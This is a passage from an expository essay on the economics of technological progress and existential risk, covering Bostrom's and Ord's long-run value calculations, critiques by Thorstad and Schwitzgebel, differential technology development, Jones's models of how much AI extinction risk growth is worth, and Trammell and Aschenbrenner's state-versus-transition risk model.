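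The three cases also differ in who made the decision, how long people had to wait and what they lost by waiting, so comparing them can't show which of these factors affected the outcome. The harm from excessive precaution is also hard to see. Many children with vitamin A deficiency die of measles or diarrhoea, and their deaths are recorded as deaths from those diseases.

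## Bringing progress forward by a year: Bostrom's and Ord's long-run calculations

The delay to Golden Rice harmed children who were already alive or soon would be. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, instead counted people who would never exist because of a delay. He concluded that each second's delay in settling space prevents more than ten trillion potential lives.

The calculation starts from the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. If each lived for about a century, every century of delay would lose 10²³ lives, or some 30 trillion a second. A less conservative version assumes that people are minds running on computers. Engineers might one day get 10⁴² operations a second out of each star, and a human brain may perform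 about 10¹⁷, which raises the loss to roughly 10²⁹ lives a second.

These numbers matter only if the extra lives would be worth living, and if each life counts equally regardless of how many others there are or how far in the future it is. Bostrom thought the argument could still hold with some discounting, but it could not hold at Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year, at which a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10⁻⁶⁴ of a life today.

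Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should put safety far ahead of speed, even though the calculation, taken alone, seems to make faster technology more valuable than almost anything else. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use the supercluster for a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of the total wellbeing, and raising the chance of getting there at all by one percentage point would gain as much. A one-point cut in existential risk is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years.

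That exchange rate depends on humanity lasting a billion years. If humanity always faced Stern's 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, even after settling other stars, one percentage point of risk would be worth only the ten years calculated earlier. For it to be worth 10 million years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in a billion and stay there. A civilisation spread over many stars might be that safe, but we can't establish that prediction through ethical reasoning.

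On a person-affecting view, the answer is less one-sided. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss he put on a similar scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. But it seemed rash to him to give less than a 1% chance that medical advances would let some people then alive survive to enjoy the settlement of space. That possibility gives a person-affecting utilitarian a strong reason for speed, because people who die of old age while others make the technology safer will never see space settled. A later section examines Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence, which takes up this trade-off.

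### Four ways to change the curve

Bostrom compared one kind of delay with one kind of risk. Ord generalises the comparison using the curve v(t) introduced earlier. The area under the curve up to humanity's end at time τ is the value of the future. An advancement slides the curve to the left, and a speed-up squeezes it horizontally. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every time. Saving a species from extinction would be a gain if the species is worth the same each year it survives. An enhancement multiplies the curve by the same factor throughout. Better values might do this if humanity adopted them just before its values became permanently fixed.

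To compare the four, suppose that life today is worth 1 a year, that this rises steadily to 100 over the next 1,000 years, and that it stays at 100 until humanity ends in a million years. The whole future is then worth just under 100 million.

| Change | New curve | Effect on total value | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by *a* years, end date fixed | v(t + a) | (final level − present level) × a | +99 for one year |
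| Advancement by *a* years, end comes sooner too | v(t + a) | −(present level) × a | −1 for one year |
| Speed-up by factor *s*, end date fixed | v(st) | (final level − average level) × (1 − 1/s) × τ | +490 for 1% |
| Speed-up by factor *s*, end comes sooner too | v(st) | −(average level) × (1 − 1/s) × τ | −990,000 for 1% |
| Gain of *b* | v(t) + b | b × τ | +1,000,000 for a gain of 1 |
| Enhancement by factor *k* | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × average level × τ | +1,000,000 for 1% |

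The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations that work for small changes. The most important feature of each formula is whether it includes τ. If humanity lasted a billion years instead of a million, the gain and the enhancement would be worth 1,000 times as much, but the advancement would still be worth 99. Reducing existential risk has the same effect as an enhancement, because it multiplies the expected value of everything that follows. In the example, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 1,000,000. A year's advancement is therefore worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival looks much more achievable, since advancing all of civilisation by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

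Ord also asks whether each change would have happened anyway. Someone who makes a scientific discovery has usually just beaten the next person to it, so the benefit lasts only until that person would have made it. Farming permanently sped up history, but people in at least five parts of the world invented it independently, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. The same may be true of enhancements, because later generations might make the same improvement. Preventing extinction passes this test more easily than anything else on the list, since nobody can undo an extinction later.

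### The missing year

The two results for an advancement, +99 and −1, come from dividing the future into three periods. A is the coming year, B is the rest of the future up to humanity's expected end, and C is the year that would have come next if humanity had lasted a year longer. Without any change, humanity gets A + B. Advancing everything by a year skips A, which is worth 1. If humanity's end date is fixed, humanity also gets C, which is worth 100, so the total rises by 99. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity gets only B, and the total falls by 1. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

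Humanity's end date is fixed if something outside human control sets it, such as an asteroid or the death of the sun. The date is linked to progress if, for example, humanity will invent a weapon that soon destroys it, or use up a resource it can't replace. In that case, faster progress only brings the weapon or the shortage closer.

The two cases differ only in the last of the million years, so the whole disagreement is about that year. In both, people in each of the first 1,000 years are about 0.1 better off than they would have been, which adds up to 99. Once life reaches 100, the advancement makes no further difference until the last year, when a linked end takes away 100.

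Pure time preference would give almost no weight to the year lost at the end. At a rate of 1.5%, the advancement with a linked end is worth +6.6 instead of −1, although the only gain is an earlier start. Ord describes progress justified in this way as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Economic models that run forever also hide the loss, because they have no last year. Ord compares them to a Ponzi scheme in which each year's benefits are taken from the next year's and the debt never falls due.

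Nobody knows which kind of end humanity faces, but the stakes are so uneven that advancing progress is a good bet even if a fixed end is unlikely. If p is the probability of a fixed end, the expected value of advancing progress is 99p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 1%. Ord gives the same calculation for a future only ten times as good as the present, where p has to be above 10%, and calls it a promising way to rescue the case for progress. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, adds that the stakes are likely to be uneven because a civilisation that lasts until some outside event destroys it has probably spread widely and governed itself well, so its final years should be especially good. By the reply's own account, the case for advancing progress fails if linked ends are, say, 15 times as likely as fixed ends and fixed ends lead to futures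 only 10 times as good.

A threshold of 1% is easy to accept, and it makes Ord's result less alarming than it first appears. But both calculations assume that progress affects the risk of extinction only by changing its date. In the example, if an advancement also raised the chance of early extinction by one in a million, that would cancel its gain, while lowering the chance by the same amount would double it. Anything powerful enough to move all of civilisation forward by a year seems very likely to change its chance of survival by at least that much. The change could be for better or worse. Moving faster might reduce the danger that comes from spending time at a risky stage, which is the subject of a later model.

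### What the area under the curve leaves out

The framework ignores the order of good and bad times, and it mostly ignores who bears the losses. The height of the curve can reflect inequality between people alive at the same time, but not between generations. An advancement that leaves one generation worse off by 50 and later generations better off by 149 in total scores the same +99 as one that harms nobody, though the difference could reasonably matter to those who lose out, such as hand-loom weavers.

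More basically, using the framework requires beliefs about how today's actions will affect the next million years. Longtermism is the view that, in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that this class is much smaller than longtermists suppose, partly because the probability of a lasting effect usually falls faster than the size of the effect grows. Suppose that an action's possible long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives. The chance of doing more good than saving 50 lives is then under one in a million, and the chance of an astronomical benefit is too small to affect the decision. Longtermists would dispute that the curve has such thin tails. Thorstad's evidence is that researchers looking for historical events whose effects lasted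 for centuries have found them to be rare.

If a year's advancement fades, as sceptics about long-run effects expect, its value is smaller but much more reliably positive, because Ord's problem goes away. Suppose the lead lasts for 50 years, after which the world is back where it would have been. In the example, the advancement is then worth about 5 instead of 99, and humanity ends on the original date whatever causes its end.

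Thorstad makes an exception for some efforts to prevent extinction, such as the Space Guard Survey, which has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. He supposes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would kill everyone, and takes 10¹³ as a low estimate of the number of future people. The survey then seems to cost $7 for each future life it can be expected to save, compared with several thousand dollars for the best charities that help people now, but the $7 appears to leave out how rare impacts are. Asteroids of that size hit Earth about once in 600,000 years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is about one in 6,000. Including that chance raises the cost to about $42,000 a life. The survey is still far cheaper per life than the charities if there will be 10¹⁶ future people, but it is more expensive on the low estimate,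 so even the most favourable case for longtermism depends on a guess about how many people there will be.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, denying that we can know what would help the world a billion years from now. To show how easily people can invent arguments about the far future, Schwitzgebel constructs one for starting a nuclear war. Suppose that the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of lasting that long then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel doesn't want anyone to act on this argument, but uses it to claim that the usual arguments for reducing existential risk rest on stories of the same kind, with numbers that nobody can check.

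The comparison isn't quite fair, because the war does good only if people stay frightened for 10,000 years, which is the kind of lasting effect that Thorstad doubts. Preventing extinction this century keeps people alive without any further assumption, though their survival may still turn out badly or last only until the next catastrophe. The objection weakens the claim that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay much more than it weakens the claim that it would be bad for everyone to die.

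### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

If tiny changes in risk outweigh a year of general progress, the order in which things arrive matters more than how soon they all arrive. Ord therefore turns to differential progress. Bostrom had already proposed a version limited to technology, called differential technological development. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes its aim as exploiting "risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". In practice this means speeding up technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend against it or replace it, and slowing the dangerous one where possible.

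Sandberg prefers this to relying on bans, because bans have a mixed record and none has been completely effective. They work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, or when hardly anyone wants it. In the 1990s the US government tried to stop advanced encryption from spreading abroad, and largely failed because code is easy to copy. If a dangerous technology is cheap and easy to hide, somebody will probably build it eventually, so it helps to have a defence ready.

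Encryption is another good example of the alternative. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break most of the codes that now protect private messages and bank accounts, so researchers are already designing new codes that it could not break. If people install the new codes first, quantum computers can arrive without exposing everyone's secrets, and nobody has to stop working on the computers. If the computers come first, anyone who owns one can read other people's data until the codes are replaced. Both histories end with the same two technologies, so judging only the final state would miss the difference.

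Sandberg points out that protective technologies have an advantage when many people act independently. If ten funders are considering a useful defence and each has only a 20% chance of recognising its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89%. But the same arithmetic applies to a dangerous invention that ten laboratories are considering, if each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. This is a reason to put effort into defences even while trying to restrain the laboratories.

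All of this requires people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance, and they have often been wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop stealth bombers. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* mentions the more general difficulty that discoveries in one field often make other discoveries possible, so a technology that is harmless in itself may lead to a dangerous one.

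Sandberg replies that prediction is often, but not always, unreliable. People could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. It is also fairly obvious that solar power is good on the whole and that a new long-lived poison is bad on the whole. Prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining features, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. This is a large exception that includes AI. Sandberg still thinks that methods for making powerful AI safe should come before powerful AI, but a method that makes a system do what its developers want may also make it more profitable to build.

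Ord notes that if advancing everything would be harmful but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts would probably be even worse than advancing everything. Those parts could include much of science, technology and economic growth, and the best policy might be to slow them while moral and institutional progress catches up. The effects of slowing them would be even harder to predict than the effects of a single invention.

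Asteroid research illustrates both the objection and a partial answer to it. Thorstad notes that some people expect research on detecting asteroids, which looks purely protective, to lead to technology for deflecting them. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it, and large asteroids hit Earth so rarely by chance that the deflector could easily be the greater danger. But governments can pay for detection now and wait to build a deflector until astronomers find an asteroid that is going to hit Earth.

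## How much extinction risk is growth worth? Jones's model

In Ord's example, a year of general progress is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of survival. Ordinary growth economics can give a very different exchange rate. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Jones asked when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. In a 2023 working paper, he found that a planner who wants to maximise everyone's wellbeing might accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for 40 years of very fast growth. If the AI were twice as dangerous, the same planner would never switch it on.

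### When to switch the AI off

Suppose the planner can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year that it kills everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. The planner chooses the number of years, T. Starting from 1, consumption per person reaches c = e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume c forever. The planner therefore maximises

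e^(−δT) × u(c),

where u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero. Population size and the discount rate make no difference, because they scale the gains and the losses equally.

Running the AI slightly longer raises wellbeing at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from an extra unit of consumption. It also puts the whole of u(c) at risk, at the rate δ. The planner should stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

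u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years a typical American has left, which is about six times yearly consumption. The right-hand side is 10. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

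In the headline case η is 1, which makes wellbeing logarithmic: u(c) = 6 + log c. A year of life is then also worth 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4, which means consumption rises about 55 times. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. The expected gain is small relative to this risk. Survivors have a wellbeing of 10, but the chance of surviving is 67%, so expected wellbeing is 6.7, compared with 6 if nobody runs the AI.

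If the yearly risk is 2%, g ÷ δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts. The planner also never starts if the risk stays at 1% but the AI raises growth only to 5%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to take the slower-growth case seriously. Tasks that AI can't yet do will limit growth without necessarily limiting the danger, since someone could do great harm by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

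### Why a planner might refuse even infinite growth

With an η of 2, the same value of life today gives u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner switches the AI off after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. With an η of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts about a 2% chance.

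Infinite consumption would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, so it can't be worth more than a one-in-seven chance of death. The accepted risk is lower still if people would get richer without the AI, as they do in Jones's second model. The planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, and any extinction happens immediately. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner discounts future wellbeing at 1% a year, after allowing for births. The table shows the largest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

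| Curvature (η) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If η is exactly 1, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher values. But 1 was the median answer when Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists about discounting. It is a reasonable choice when consumption might triple in a century, and those who chose it probably weren't thinking about infinite wealth. With the philosophers' median of 1.25, the planner would accept a risk of about 17% for 10% growth, so a modest disagreement about η makes a large difference to the accepted risk.

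### Trading extinction risk for longer lives

AI that speeds up science might also cure diseases. If it halves the death rate, the accepted risk jumps to more than 25%, even for planners with a high η. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and extinction is bad for the people who die because they lose years of life. Jones therefore describes the benefit and the risk as "in the same units".

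A simplified calculation shows where the 25% comes from. Suppose consumption never changes, so curvature doesn't affect the result. The planner's 1% discount rate and the 1% death rate together reduce the weight of future wellbeing by 2% a year, so the future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of present wellbeing. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5% and makes the future worth about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so the planner would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction to halve the death rate.

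This is a very large medical benefit, since it raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The comparison also assumes medicine would never improve without the AI. If ordinary research would halve the death rate after 50 years, the accepted risk in the simplified calculation would fall from 25% to about 16%. A narrower AI that helped medical researchers without endangering everyone would further weaken the case for accepting the risk.

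Giving more weight to the future has opposite effects depending on whether the AI lengthens lives. Jones reduces the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. With an η of 2, the extinction risk accepted in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate doesn't change, because the future that extinction would destroy now counts for more. If the death rate halves, the accepted risk rises to 91%. Much of this increase comes from extra people rather than longer lives, because the birth rate stays the same and fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones also considers a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, where doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%, though this figure too depends on taking an impersonal view.

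### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop the AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it infected. In response, the United States reduced economic activity, giving up nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount, so the comparison shows only that people will make large economic sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size.

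The value of life gives a more direct argument. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year. The $100,000 is the most each person should pay to remove the whole risk, and the right amount also depends on how much the spending would reduce it.

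In Jones's baseline case, AI carries a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting future people equal in number to the present population, each with twice as much at stake as a typical living American, raises the average to 18.4%.

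These figures look much too high given Jones's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP costs each person $85,000 and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The mistake seems to be in the units. The March 2025 draft sets income for the whole decade equal to 1 but values a life at 180, the number of years of consumption that $10 million would buy, so it effectively prices a life at about $100 million. If both are measured in years, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero.

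The argument for spending still holds if the risk is greater. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and consistent units, the other baseline assumptions support spending about 8% of GDP a year. A smaller programme might also be worthwhile if the first projects are the most effective. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggested that $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, was easy to justify. Over ten years that would cost each American about $3,000, so it would be worth the money if it reduced the risk by 0.03 percentage points. I find this much more persuasive than the simulations, though it depends on researchers having good uses for $100 billion.

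### Safe growth and uncertain risks

In the first model, a society that switches off the AI never grows again. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would also make people 55 times richer, in about 200 years instead of the 40 it takes with the AI. The AI then mostly brings wealth forward, the kind of change Ord calls an advancement, so less risk is worth accepting. In the second model, with an η of 2 and growth of 10% a year with the AI, the planner accepts a 4.9% risk, compared with about 12% if there were no growth without the AI.

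The planner also knows exactly how dangerous the AI is. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. With logarithmic wellbeing, a planner who has to choose immediately would run the AI for about seven and a half years, raising expected wellbeing from 6 to only 6.04. A planner who could find out the true risk first would run the AI for 40 years if the risk were 1% and not at all if it were 2%. Expected wellbeing would then be 6.35, a gain about ten times larger. This assumes that the planner can learn the risk without running the AI. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers people who learn both by using a technology, which is risky, and by waiting, which delays the benefits.

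Safety research could also lower the risk. In Jones's first model, research that halved the yearly risk from 2% to 1% would change the best policy from never running the AI to running it for 40 years. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies an AI company that divides its computing power between safety research, more capable models and customers. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The company could instead first put all its computing power into safety. Because its computing power keeps growing, it could later repeat the original development schedule with a smaller share and use the rest for more safety research.

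In one version of this policy, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. But nobody knows how productive safety research will be, and if it is less than 57% as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk below the proposed limit without delaying development by more than a year. The 8% is an illustration rather than a prediction, because the scenario rests on forecasters' judgements.

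### Rivals instead of a planner

No planner controls AI development, and a company that decides whether to launch doesn't bear all the losses if something goes wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, compares two rivals with a planner who counts the losses to both. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each rival would lose 100. Leaving out the cost of investment, the planner would launch only if success were worth at least 22, while a company that counted only its own loss would launch at 11. Competition can make this problem worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, companies race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

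### Extinction that comes later

Extinction might also come long after people adopt the AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that takes over and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner adopts the AI only if the delay is at least 196 years. At that discount rate, wellbeing 196 years away counts for 0.28% of its full value, so certain extinction then is about as bad for the planner as a 0.28% risk now. If the yearly risk keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never adopts the AI.

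The 0.28% depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner value life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years of consumption. With Jones's figure of six years and everything else unchanged, the accepted risk would be about 16%. The way people and governments treat ordinary risks supports Jones's figure much better.

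### Can small risks tell us the price of extinction?

The $10 million value of life comes from choices about small risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death values their life at $10 million by this measure, but that doesn't mean they would accept certain death for that sum. In Jones's equations, people become less willing to trade safety for money as the risk grows, and η determines how quickly. If η is 1, someone who consumes $40,000 a year would play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, in return for about $133,000 a year for life. If η is 2, they would refuse any amount of money. Most people would probably refuse the $133,000 offer, which counts against the logarithmic case (η = 1) and its one-in-three gamble with extinction.

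Growiec and Prettner caution that η serves more than one purpose. Economists use it to describe how people spread consumption over time, but it need not also describe how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. For a person who cares only about their own survival, the two are the same. But if 10% of people die, the survivors can raise the orphans and continue what the dead started. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the accepted risk.

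Rich and poor people may also disagree about how much risk to accept, which a calculation based on the average American's value of life leaves out. In the logarithmic case, a year of life is worth only 3.7 years of consumption to someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American. That person would want to run the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%, which the average American would refuse. They can't each have the level of risk they prefer, because extinction would kill them both.

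## Is standing still safe? The Trammell and Aschenbrenner model

In Jones's first model, the risk of extinction ends permanently once the planner switches off the AI. The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner think this assumption is wrong. If dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops inventing remains exposed to it and may never find the inventions that would make it safe. They conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

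Their claim has changed over the years. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that faster growth adds to the danger at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. In that version, the hazard rate rose with consumption and fell with spending on safety. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review on the EA Forum, called the conclusions "not very robust", partly because they depended on one very simple equation. Thorstad objected that the worst dangers plausibly come from technology rather than consumption, according to *Summary*, a forum digest of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner made the hazard depend on technology, included the risk from developing new technology, and concluded that speeding up all technology together typically lowers total risk. The December 2025 version instead looks for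 the safest growth rate, which allows for the possibility that growth can be too fast.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk, such as the danger from a nuclear arsenal, builds up the longer a society stays at its current level of technology. Transition risk comes from developing new technology, for example by running an experiment that nobody has tried before.

Suppose a society must pass through a dangerous stage to reach safety, and the state risk during that stage is 0.5% a year. If the crossing takes 100 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 39%. If it takes 50 years, the chance is 22%. A society that stops partway has a 50% chance of catastrophe within 139 years and a more than 99% chance within 1,000.

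Transition risk may or may not change this. If each step carries a fixed risk however quickly the next one follows, speed has no effect on the total transition risk, and crossing faster is still safer. But steps in quick succession might be more dangerous, because people have less time to learn from one before taking the next. Let S be the number of steps in the stage, g the number taken each year, and a the yearly state risk. If the yearly transition risk is kg², so that it rises with the square of speed, the crossing takes S/g years and the cumulative hazard is

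H = (a + kg²) × S/g = aS/g + kSg.

As speed increases, the state term falls and the transition term rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at g = √(a/k). The table assumes 100 steps and a transition risk of 0.25% per step for a society that takes two steps a year.

| Years to cross | State risk only | With transition risk fixed per step | With transition risk rising with the square of speed |
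|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 71% | 65% |
| 100 | 39% | 53% | 46% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| 25 | 12% | 31% | 46% |
| 12.5 | 6% | 27% | 65% |

This illustration is much simpler than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but it agrees with their results. In their model, transition risk is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. If society does nothing to reduce the risk, faster progress lowers the total transition risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. The last column of the table uses a ζ of 2. *Strategy* (2026), an essay in the business newsletter 2PM, quotes the passage from the December 2025 version that combines both kinds of risk. When transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to grow, but the safest growth rate stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at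 all".

So the safest growth rate is above zero, but faster growth is not always safer. Jones's trade-off applies only above the safest rate, because below it faster growth both makes people richer and reduces total risk. In the last column, a society that crosses in 25 years runs the same risk as one that takes 100. To find out whether it is going too fast, a society would need to know a and k, and nobody has measured either for the world as a whole.

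### Does every frozen world end in catastrophe?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed is strongest when all risk is state risk. The total risk is then the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time, and faster progress compresses the curve by shortening the time spent at each level of risk. If later technology becomes safe quickly enough, the area is finite, and shrinking it improves the chance of survival. If it doesn't, the area is infinite, and a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed. Faster progress therefore can't raise the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it brings the most dangerous years closer and so looks reckless to people at the time.

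Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a return to the technology of 1924. The world might be safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the early years of biotechnology again. If they kept going back, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

This reasoning counts only the chance of surviving indefinitely. A society that stops at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year will last 10,000 years on average, while one that moves on to technology with a permanent hazard rate of 1% a year will last about 100. Both have zero chance of surviving forever, but far more people live in the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy if lasting safety is impossible. Their argument against stopping therefore depends on a good chance that later technology, or the way people use it, will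 be safe.

### Richer societies buy more safety

Technology has probably made humanity less safe over the past century, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that this trend might reverse because safety is a luxury. As in Jones's AI models, people value life more highly relative to consumption as they get richer, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk might therefore rise and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rose and then fell as countries developed. In 1998 Nancy Stokey showed how pollution could follow the same path.

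The idea that growth shifts people's priorities towards safety also appears in Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that inventors in Jones's model, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, choose between ordinary technology and technology that protects lives.

In the 2024 version, technology improves at a fixed rate and a planner decides how much potential consumption to give up for safety. With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, but halving the share of potential consumption that people keep cuts the hazard rate to a quarter. When technology doubles, people can therefore keep their old standard of living and halve the hazard rate by putting all the new capacity into safety. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, because if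 the hazard rate rose even when all new wealth went into safety, people could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

Once the planner starts spending on safety, the best policy is to continue until giving up a little more consumption would cost as much wellbeing as it saves. This makes the hazard rate proportional to

c^(1 − η) ÷ v,

where c is consumption, η is its curvature and v is the value the planner places on the future. If η is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so v levels off and the hazard rate falls as people get richer. With an η of 1.5, it eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. If η is exactly 1, v keeps growing but the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, because the yearly risks still add up to infinity. Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting safety only if η is above 1. At the surveyed economists'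 median of 1 the mechanism just fails, while the philosophers' 1.25 is enough.

The simulation starts in 1949, with an η of 1.5 and both growth and the planner's discount rate at 2% a year. The hazard rate rises to 0.1% a year today and peaks around the middle of this century, when the planner starts giving up consumption for safety. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, counting from today, is about 65%. In the long run, the share of potential consumption that people keep falls by 1.2% a year, so society eventually spends most of what it could consume on safety. Even so, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year.

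In the simulation, jumping today to the technology of ten years from now would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That is about 0.07 points for each year skipped, or about 700 times the one-in-a-million improvement that is worth as much as a year of progress in Ord's example. If the simulation is even roughly right, the effect of general progress on risk matters much more than getting its benefits a year sooner. But halving the hazard rate for the next 20 years would improve survival slightly more than the ten-year jump, and might be much easier than moving all of civilisation forward by a decade.

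### What if countries choose separately?

The planner in these models acts for the whole world. Aschenbrenner posted the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the EA Forum (leopold 2019), where a reader quoted an objection by the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman thinks that assuming a global planner removes nearly all of the problem. A planner who weighed consumption against danger for everyone would build no nuclear arsenals. Real governments pay the full cost of their own precautions, but most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. They also build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

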